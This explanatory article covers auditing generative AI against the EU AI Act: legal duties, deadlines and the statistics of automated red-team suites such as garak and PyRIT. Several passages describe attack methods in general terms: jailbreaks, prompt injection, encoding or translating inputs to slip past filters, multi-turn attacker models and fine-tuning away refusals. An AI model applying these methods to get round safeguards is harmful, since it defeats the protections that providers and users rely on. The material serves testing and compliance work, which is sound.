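# Auditing generative AI against the EU AI Act with red-team test suites

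## What does the AI Act require of generative AI, and from whom?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. For generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, the Act requires companies to document their models, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and mark synthetic content. Companies with the most capable models must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The Act bans a few practices outright. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

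Many of these companies already red-team their products, which means they deliberately try to make a model or system fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In the automated version, software sends a product hundreds or thousands of hostile or probing inputs and scores the replies. The result is a dated score, which is easy to present as evidence of compliance. Its value as evidence depends first on the law, because a score can only support a claim about a particular duty, and different companies have different duties.

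### Models and systems, providers and deployers

The Act regulates models separately from the products that contain them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications. An AI system is a working product whose software infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A language model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a chat window, standing instructions or a filter.

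Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended definitions, which classify companies by what they do. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

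Suppose a company in Paris trains a large language model and sells access to it. A company in Munich buys access and builds a customer-service chatbot, which a travel agency puts on its website. The Paris company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Munich company is the provider of an AI system, and the travel agency is the system's deployer. A customer who uses the chatbot is neither a provider nor a deployer and has no duties under the Act. The Act applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, so it would still cover the Paris company if that company were based in San Francisco. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

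Because the duties are split, a red-team run against the bare Paris model is evidence about whether the Paris company meets its duties, but only weak evidence about the Munich chatbot. The chatbot has its own instructions and filters, so it may behave better or worse than the underlying model. Results from the chatbot are likewise weak evidence about the model, since the chatbot may refuse every hostile request because of a filter that the model's other customers do not have.

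If the Paris company also sells its own chatbot, as most large AI developers do, it is the provider of both a model and a system and has two sets of duties.

### Five layers of duty

Five layers of the Act can apply to generative AI, and several can apply to the same product. Each maximum fine in the table is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The figures come from Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reference edition of the amended text.

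| Layer | Party bound | Supervisor | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 53: documentation, copyright policy and training summary for all general-purpose models | Model provider | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 55: extra duties for models with systemic risk | Model provider | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 50: disclosure and marking | System provider for some duties, deployer for others | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for certain systems | €15 million or 3% |
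| High-risk requirements | Mainly the system provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | As for Article 50, with more exceptions in favour of national authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 5: prohibited practices | Anyone who markets, puts into service or uses the system in the banned way | As for Article 50 | €35 million or 7% |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Legally the two are the same body, since under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. Market surveillance authorities, usually national bodies, check AI systems on the market.

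Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Two annexes list what the documentation must contain. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

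"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as serious harm to public health or security that can spread through the many products using the model. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) to train it. Training compute is a crude stand-in for capability, but a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article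 55* requires providers of models in this class to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 50 applies to systems regardless of how powerful the model is. Its requirements include telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Act generally exempts systems released under open-source licences, but not those that are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50.

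Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. The Munich chatbot is not high-risk while it answers questions about refunds. If a recruitment firm adapted it to rank job applicants, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system. The Munich company would then have to give the firm documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Red-team findings are part of what a company knows about failure modes, so it may have to share results collected for internal use with a customer.

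Article 5 bans practices such as harmful manipulation and social scoring. The Omnibus added bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans can also apply to a general image generator whose maker never intended such use, if its safeguards are poor enough.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 or Article 53 is normally €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. Under the rules for AI systems, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 for an Article 50 breach. The Omnibus gave somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies the same relief, except for banned practices. Neither concession applies to fines for model providers. The same start-up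 would risk up to €15 million if it breached Article 53.

Anyone who gives test results to an authority should know that misleading it is a separate offence. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% for AI systems. For model providers, *Article 101*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets the same 3% limit for incorrect or incomplete answers to an information request as for breaking the underlying rules. The Commission can fine a model provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

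### Who supervises a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model

Originally, national authorities generally supervised systems and the AI Office supervised models, with some overlap where one company made both. The old Article 75, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system whose provider had also developed the model, without describing those powers as exclusive.

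The Omnibus's new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems. The rule now also applies when separate companies within the same undertaking (roughly, a corporate group) develop the model and the system. It extends to any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regardless of who developed the underlying model.

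In the running example, the AI Office supervises the Paris company's own chatbot, and a German authority supervises the Munich company's. If the Paris company bought the Munich company, the AI Office would supervise both chatbots. The travel agency stays under national supervision either way, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

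Exceptions apply where a specialist national authority already exists. They cover AI in products under the Annex I laws, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The practical effect on generative AI is still large because the best-known chatbots run on their makers' own models, so a single authority in Brussels now judges both the model and the product. It can fine the provider of such a system up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those not on the ordinary list of finable offences.

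### When each part applies

Secondary summaries disagree about when the Omnibus itself took effect. The Official Journal of the European Union settles the matter: it published the text on 24 July 2026, and the final article provides for entry into force on the third day after publication, which was 27 July. That was six days before high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply. With the amendments in place, these are the dates that matter for generative AI:

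- **2 August 2025.** The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began for new general-purpose models. The power to fine model providers did not, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* makes an exception for Article 101.
- **2 August 2026.** This is the Act's general date of application. Article 50 began to apply, and so did the Commission's power to fine model providers.
- **2 December 2026.** Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until this day to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). The two new bans in Article 5 started on the same day. The older bans had applied since 2 February 2025.
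- **2 August 2027.** Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by now.
- **2 December 2027.** High-risk requirements begin for the uses in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028.** High-risk requirements begin for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

The four-month grace period that ended in December 2026 applied only to the machine-readable marking of synthetic content, and only to systems already on sale when it began. A generator launched in September 2026 had to mark its output from its first day. From 2 August 2026, chatbot providers had to tell users that they were talking to a machine.

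Article 111(3) of the original Act, which the Omnibus did not change, sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for older models. This deadline is easy to miss because the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that date only as the one by which countries should have set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out new systems. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported the deadline for older models when the model rules began in 2025. Before asking for a model's Article 53 file, an auditor therefore needs to know when the provider first placed the model on the market.

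Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the necessary technical standards and national authorities were late. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities that use such systems, and the providers that supply them, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how far this exemption protects generative products, because many of them get a new underlying model every few months, and it would be hard to argue that replacing the model never counts as a significant design change.

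### Regulation, guidelines, code and standard

Companies cite four kinds of text as "the AI Act," and much of what they cite is not part of the Act. The four kinds differ in what a company can gain or lose by following them.

The AI Act and the Omnibus are both EU regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass them again. Their articles and annexes are legally binding. The recitals, which form the long numbered preamble, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties.

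The Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. For example, the Act does not specify how much retraining would make the Munich company the provider of a new general-purpose model. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission proposed a rule of thumb based on whether the retraining used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Companies have good reason to follow the guidelines, since the Commission is also the enforcer and Article 99 requires member states to take them into account in their penalty rules. But the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on interpretation and may disagree with the Commission.

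Generative AI has two voluntary codes of practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of July 2025 covers the model duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Content Transparency Code of June 2026 covers marking, detection and labelling under Article 50. A model provider may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code to demonstrate compliance, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. A provider that neither signs it nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing can also help a provider that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

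Signing a code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. If it finds the code for Article 50 inadequate, it may still lay down common rules itself, and those would bind everyone.

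A presumption of conformity usually comes from a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The legal effect begins once the Official Journal cites the standard. A company that follows it is then presumed compliant for whatever the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, and following them brings the same presumption. The Act offers both routes for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. It offers neither for Article 50, so following a standard cannot give a chatbot provider a presumption of conformity with the disclosure rules. A commercial red-team suite that advertises "AI Act compliance" has no such authority unless its tests follow one of the recognised texts and its vendor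 can show where.

### Where the Act mentions adversarial testing

The Act does not define red teaming. Among its articles, the closest reference is in Article 55(1)(a), which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Annex XI gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing and requires a detailed description, "where applicable", of the measures a provider took to carry out such testing, whether internal or external.

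The passage on adversarial testing in Annex XI is in the annex's second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models must document how they tested the model and with what results, but no provision requires that testing to be adversarial. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, interprets the passage too broadly, as a requirement on providers in general.

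Red teaming also appears in recital 13 of the Omnibus, in connection with the new ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Producing such material is normally a crime, even for a tester. Under the recital, the ban should not stop red teaming meant to check compliance, where national law recognises a defence for it. A company that wants to test whether its own image generator can produce such material therefore has to check the criminal law of the country where it runs the tests.

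The rest of the Act does not mention adversarial testing, but its provisions differ in how far they make it necessary in practice. Article 50 sets results to achieve, such as users knowing that they are dealing with a machine, and lets the provider choose how to check them. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, but it does not require hostile inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to make a model err. A provider would struggle to show that a system resists such attacks without trying any, so some form of red teaming is a practical necessity under Article 15. The new bans in Article 5 have a similar effect, since a provider may have to show that its safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse.

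## How does an automated red-team test suite work, and what does its score mean?

Automated red-team suites in current use include NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, promptfoo (from a developer of the same name), and Inspect (from the UK government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). Their parts have different names, but a run follows much the same steps in each.

### One run, from target to log

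Suppose the Munich company wants to test whether users can trick its travel chatbot into revealing other customers' bookings. Its testers put a fictitious booking into a copy of the database, so no real traveller's data is at risk, and connect a red-team test suite to the chatbot.

Testers first have to define the target, which is whatever receives the inputs. Here the target is the finished chatbot, because the Munich company's duties concern the whole system, not the model alone.

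The target's settings can also affect the result, so a result for one configuration may not hold for another. These settings include the standing instructions, the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Unless the temperature is very low, the same question can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes these settings in its definition of the system under test.

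A probe is an input or family of inputs aimed at one kind of failure. In the Munich test, it might be a request for another traveller's itinerary, worded a hundred different ways. Probes have to fit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose score can mislead if the probes have nothing to do with banking.

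Many suites can transform an input before sending it, for instance by translating, paraphrasing or encoding it. garak calls the component that does this a "buff", and PyRIT calls it a "converter". The change may get a request past a filter that would block the plain version. Some attacks run over several turns. In these, a second language model acts as the attacker, reading each reply and writing the next message until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit.

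The suite stores each reply. Because replies vary, it often sends the same input more than once. By default, garak sends each input five times, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

The judge then decides whether each reply is a failure. A judge can be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model. In the Munich test, a rule could search every reply for the fictitious traveller's name. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would miss a reply that revealed the hotel and dates without the name. A language model given written criteria could catch that reply, though it also makes mistakes.

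Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that early versions of PyRIT looked for a password in the output, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. This did not scale to more complex tests, so its developers turned to language models as judges. Those judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful, and they missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite phrasing. The team eventually had people label several hundred replies to measure how often the judges were wrong.

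After judging, the suite adds up the verdicts, but some attempts have none because a connection failed or the judge's output was unreadable. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that if a run continues after such problems, Inspect leaves those attempts out of the total. Ten failures in 500 attempts is a rate of 2%, but if 100 of those attempts had no verdict, the rate would be 10 in 400, or 2.5%. The missing attempts may also differ from the rest. For example, a judge model could refuse to assess very harmful text, which would exclude the most important replies from the score.

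The last product of a run is the log. garak writes an entry for every attempt and a separate "hit log" of the failures. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a fuller record for Inspect, with the task, the model, the settings, every input and reply, the scores and any errors. For many model providers, the Inspect log also includes each request's identifier, so an outsider can match the log against the provider's own records. If a tester corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value and can hold the editor's name and reason. The log is not tamper-proof, however, because the same software can also change and save it without using that function.

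### How the four suites differ

In the table, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The version numbers come from the projects' release pages, including Microsoft's *PyRIT* and UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). The promptfoo entry draws on Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, which includes sample configurations.

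| Suite | Developer | What it tests | How it judges | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak 0.18.0 | NVIDIA | More than 190 ready-made probes for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, misinformation and other weaknesses | Detectors matched to each probe, some of which search for fixed strings | Every attempt, with a separate log of failures |
| PyRIT 1.2.1 | Microsoft | Ready-made scenarios and custom attacks, over one or several turns | True/false verdicts or graded scores, from language models, content filters or the tester's own rules | Conversations, scores and attack results, in a database |
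| promptfoo | Promptfoo | Categories of weakness ("plugins") combined with methods of attack ("strategies") | Language models with written criteria for pass and fail | A configuration file with the target, its purpose, the number of tests, the plugins and the strategies |
| Inspect 0.3.287 | UK AISI | Whatever tasks the tester supplies | Rules, language models or several judges together | Settings, every input and reply, scores, errors and later edits |

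garak is the closest to a ready-made scan. Unless the tester narrows the selection, it runs all its active probes with the detectors that each probe recommends. PyRIT is closer to a construction kit, and two PyRIT results may have little in common except the software. An auditor who learns only the name of the tool has therefore learned little about the test. Some suites also label their tests with the law, as in the AI Act preset that Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* describes.

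The record should also include the version number. Inspect had nine releases between 12 and 31 October 2026. A release earlier that month changed the order in which some tests send text and images to a model, and according to its release note, scores might change when testers repeat those tests.

garak can also compare a product with a reference group of recent models. As NVIDIA's *Calibration* explains, it reports how many standard deviations the product's pass rate lies above or below the group's average. A product can do very well on this scale and still fail most of the attempts, if the other models fail even more of them. Anyone using garak results as evidence about a legal duty should therefore ask for the absolute rate too.

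The suites' documentation includes some measurements of how accurate the judges are. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares several PyRIT judges with human labels. One judge, which counts every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, found 96% of the real successes, but 24% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Another checks directly whether the attack reached its goal. Only 11% of the replies it flagged were false alarms, but it missed 30% of the real successes. If a judge's instructions, underlying model or temperature change, Microsoft treats it as a new judge that needs its own measurements. NVIDIA's *Detector Quality Metrics* states that some of garak's detectors have no such measurements.

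### What the attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the usual headline figure:

attack success rate = attempts that the judge counts as failures ÷ attempts with a verdict

A lower attack success rate is better, because each successful attack is a test the product failed. Some tools show the pass rate instead, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

If the Munich company's suite makes 500 attempts and the judge flags 10 of the replies, the rate is 2%. This rate describes one judge's verdicts on one collection of inputs, sent to one configuration of the product. It does not mean that one customer conversation in fifty goes wrong, because most customers never try to trick the chatbot, and those who do will not pick their messages at random from the suite's list.

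The score also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose the 500 attempts consist of 100 different inputs, each sent five times. The ten failures might all come from two inputs that failed every time, or from ten inputs that failed once each. The rate per attempt is 2% either way, but the share of inputs that produced at least one failure is 2% in the first case and 10% in the second. Both figures are called "attack success rate", and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't make clear which one they report.

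### How much of the score is chance

Another 500 attempts on the same chatbot would probably not produce exactly ten failures. A confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range for the true failure rate. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

For yes-or-no results, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and remains reliable when the sample is small or the rate is close to zero. With an observed rate p, a number of attempts n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

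(p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 10 failures in 500 attempts, a score of 2%, this gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the next version of the chatbot scored 1.5% on a run of the same size, the company could not conclude from the two scores alone that the chatbot had become safer.

A run with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts all pass is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. (The Wilson formula gives 1.3%, because a two-sided interval allows for error at both ends.) The upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 3,000 clean attempts to bring it down to 0.1%.

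These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but the five replies to one input are not. An input that works once will probably work again. In the extreme case, where all five replies to an input always have the same result, the company effectively has 2 failures among 100 inputs, and the interval widens to about 0.6% to 7.0%. Inspect can allow for this by grouping related attempts and using a smaller effective sample.

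garak takes a different approach to the interval. According to NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak*, its default method is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results themselves and looks at how much the rate varies between them. In its plain form, the bootstrap is no help after a clean run. Every sample drawn from 300 passes contains only passes, so the interval comes out as 0% to 0%.

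An interval of this kind does not account for a poor choice of probes. If the suite never tries the kind of input that makes the model fail, more attempts will only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate for the kinds it does try.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The same calculations also take the judge's verdicts as correct. Two figures describe how far that is true. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. If testers know both, they can correct the observed rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges:

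corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed rate is 2% and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the corrected rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%.

In the example of 500 replies, a true rate of 1.3% means about six real failures. The judge catches about five of them and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 494 or so harmless replies, or about five. Only half of the ten flagged replies are therefore real failures. When failures are rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can produce as many flags as the real failures do.

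The corrected rate therefore depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 2.5% if the specificity were 100%, and zero if the specificity were 98%, because false alarms alone would then account for all ten flags. Testers have to estimate the specificity from replies that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in that estimate. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 labelled failures and 99 of 100 labelled harmless replies, the interval for the corrected rate runs from 0% to about 4.2%, which is wider than the interval for the uncorrected rate. With 1,000 labelled harmless replies and the same specificity, it still runs from 0% to about 3.5%.

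A specificity of 99% is also optimistic for some judges. Microsoft's published figures for the two PyRIT judges imply specificities of roughly 72% and 92%. Even at 92%, a run of 500 harmless replies would produce about 40 false alarms, four times the number of flags in the example. The labelled replies in Microsoft's collection may well be harder to judge than the flat refusals that make up most of a typical run. If so, the collection's error rates can't be used to correct that run's results, and the company testing its chatbot needs labels for a sample of the chatbot's own replies.

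Correcting the score for the judge's errors is unreliable when the judge is poor. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

When 300 attempts produce no flagged failures, the 1% upper bound applies to how often the judge flags a failure, not how often the system fails. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1.25%. If it catches only one in five, the bound is about 5%. If nobody has measured what share the judge catches, the result gives no upper bound on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about automated judges of customer-transaction agents.

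Judge errors also complicate comparisons between products. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail on 50% of attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge misses more failures from one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so their scores come out at 46% and 60%. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that the choice of judge can move vulnerability scores by up to 33% in either direction.

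### What happens when an attacker tries again

A real attacker is free to try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Promptfoo extends the calculation to 39.5% over 50 attempts and 98% over 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries per goal and the competing method a single output, so their success rates, 89% and 31%, measured different things.

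Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some inputs are much more likely to work than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each of 100 inputs works 1% of the time. With ten tries each, about 9.6% of them would then succeed at least once. It could also mean that one input always works and the other 99 never do, in which case the share that succeeds stays at 1% even after ten tries. Telling which is closer to the truth requires results for each input.

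Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of the Llama 2 model. About 20% of single tries succeeded at nearly every temperature, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to work, while it raised others from almost no chance to a small chance on each try, which added up over 49 tries.

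An attacker who reads a refusal and rewords the request also has a better chance on the next try than the formula assumes, and in a multi-turn attack each message builds on the ones before. The provider can lower the attacker's chances by blocking an account after several suspicious messages. The 9.6% therefore illustrates how quickly small risks can grow, but a company that wants to know how likely an attacker is to succeed within ten tries has to test its chatbot with ten-try attacks.

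### How automated suites differ from other tests

In expert red teaming, people attack the product themselves. They can choose each input based on the last reply and notice kinds of failure that no existing probe covers. Srivastava and colleagues describe this work as slow, expensive, inconsistent and hard to repeat often, which is why automation is attractive. Expert findings are usually examples, and they often cannot be turned into a rate because the experts did not sample their inputs from a defined collection. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such a finding to an "existence proof", since one reproducible case shows that a safeguard can fail but not how often. The two approaches work well together, as the company can turn a new failure found by an expert into a probe and run it against every later version.

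A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability (elicitation). Refusing a dangerous request is a pass in a red-team run but a missing answer in a capability evaluation, where Inspect by default scores a detected refusal as zero. A model that refuses every question about dangerous chemistry could have an attack success rate of 0% and a low capability score, yet still have all the knowledge, which a better jailbreak might release. A low score on either test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

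Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person do harm. Researchers typically give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well both do on the same task. The result depends on what the participants already know and can find elsewhere, which an automated suite does not measure. A suite may count a reply as a failure even if it contains nothing beyond what is in a textbook. It may also pass a series of replies that look harmless individually but together get a beginner past the steps where most beginners fail.

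## How is a legal obligation turned into a test?

Legal duties use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust", which an attack success rate doesn't measure directly. To use the rate as evidence of compliance, someone has to break the legal text down into statements that a test could prove false. This takes six steps, and each involves choices that the law leaves open.

### From clause to record

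Testers start with a clause, the passage that creates the duty. One clause can contain several duties, so they divide it into sub-requirements that a company can meet or break separately. They then turn each sub-requirement into a checkable claim about a particular product, specific enough for evidence to contradict it. For each claim, they choose a metric, the quantity to measure, and a threshold, the value that separates a pass from a failure. Finally, they run the test and keep a record of the measurement and the reasons for their earlier choices.

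The table shows these steps for one clause. The example assumes that the Paris company has signed the General-Purpose AI Code and wants to show that its model's safeguards meet Measure 5.1. The figures are invented.

| Step | Result for the Paris company | Choice left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clause | Safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Which texts apply to this company and model |
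| Sub-requirement | Refusals and filters must withstand jailbreaks | How to divide the clause, and whether the parts cover all of it |
| Checkable claim | An outsider using the hosted service cannot get usable help with attacking a power grid | Which attacker, which harm and which version of the product |
| Metric and threshold | At most a 5% chance of success within 50 tries | What to count, and how much failure to accept |
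| Test | Multi-turn attacks on the model with its filters switched on | Which probes, which judge and how many attempts |
| Record | Logs, version numbers and reasons for each choice | What to keep, and in how much detail |

A mistake in an early step cannot be fixed in a later one. For example, if a company lets customers download its model but tests only the hosted service, even a perfect test will not cover the downloaded version.

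### The choices behind Measure 5.1

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes the first step towards a test in Measure 5.1 of its safety and security chapter, which gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of adversarial pressure. In a fine-tuning attack, somebody retrains the model on new examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. The measure also requires signatories to consider how they release and distribute the model.

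The Code suggests mitigations such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. These fail in different ways. A jailbreak suite can test refusals and filters, but it cannot show whether a customer could restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. A provider that relies on several mitigations therefore needs several sub-requirements.

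The provider must also choose what kind of attacker to simulate. Under the Code's rules for evaluations, testers must at least match the skill of the "misuse actors" in the provider's risk scenarios, but the provider writes those scenarios. If they include only curious amateurs, a weak test will meet this requirement. The Code's glossary precisely describes one attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. But this definition is for Measure 6.1, which concerns protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access, and nothing in the Code applies it to jailbreaks.

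A low attack success rate on a hosted model is almost no evidence of how well a downloadable version would resist attacks. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block suspicious accounts and update its filters when a new jailbreak appears. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a copy without the filters, retrain it and keep attacking it indefinitely.

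The next step is to set a threshold, for which the Code gives no number. The Code links the robustness of safeguards to whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and leaves the provider to define "acceptable". For the main systemic risks, the provider does this by defining tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the provider must add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that attackers get around. A tier describes how dangerous the model's abilities are but does not determine how many jailbreaks may succeed, so the provider has to work out that limit separately.

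Suppose the Paris company expects 20 capable attackers a year, blocks each of them after 50 tries, and accepts no more than one expected success a year. Each attacker can have at most a 5% chance of success. If the tries are independent, that allows a success rate of about 0.1% per try, and the company needs roughly 2,900 test attempts with no successes to support the claim with 95% confidence. If it expects 200 attackers, the limit falls to about 0.01% per try, and it needs about 30,000 such attempts. The number of tests required for the same model therefore depends on the company's guess about its attackers. The calculation also fails if one attacker publishes a working jailbreak for the others to copy.

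A threshold also needs a decision rule. The Munich chatbot's score was 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. It would pass a 3% limit if the company compared the limit with the score itself, but fail if the company used the upper end of the interval. The required safety margin is a good reason to use the upper end, but the Code does not prescribe either comparison.

Finally, under Measure 4.2, the signatory decides whether the result is good enough, and may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must then give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how its safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1 and where they fall short, and the AI Office can still disagree with its decision.

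### COMPL-AI, a map of the whole Act

The first large attempt to apply this process to language models predates the Code. Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI searched the entire Act for requirements they could translate into tests (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024, *COMPL-AI Framework*).

They grouped the work under the six ethical principles in recital 27, such as transparency, and derived 18 technical requirements from the Act's text. They concluded that the principle of human agency and oversight places no technical requirement on the model itself. For most of the other principles, they chose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. For example, they turned Article 50's duty to inform users about AI into 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, in which the model had to deny being human.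 To test resistance to cyberattacks, they used collections of handwritten attack prompts.

The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, nine open and three closed. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The models are now several generations old, so the results are only of historical interest.

| Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness and predictability | 0.53 (Mistral-7B) | 0.90 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
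| Cyberattack resilience | 0.27 (Mistral-7B) | 0.80 (Claude 3 Opus) |
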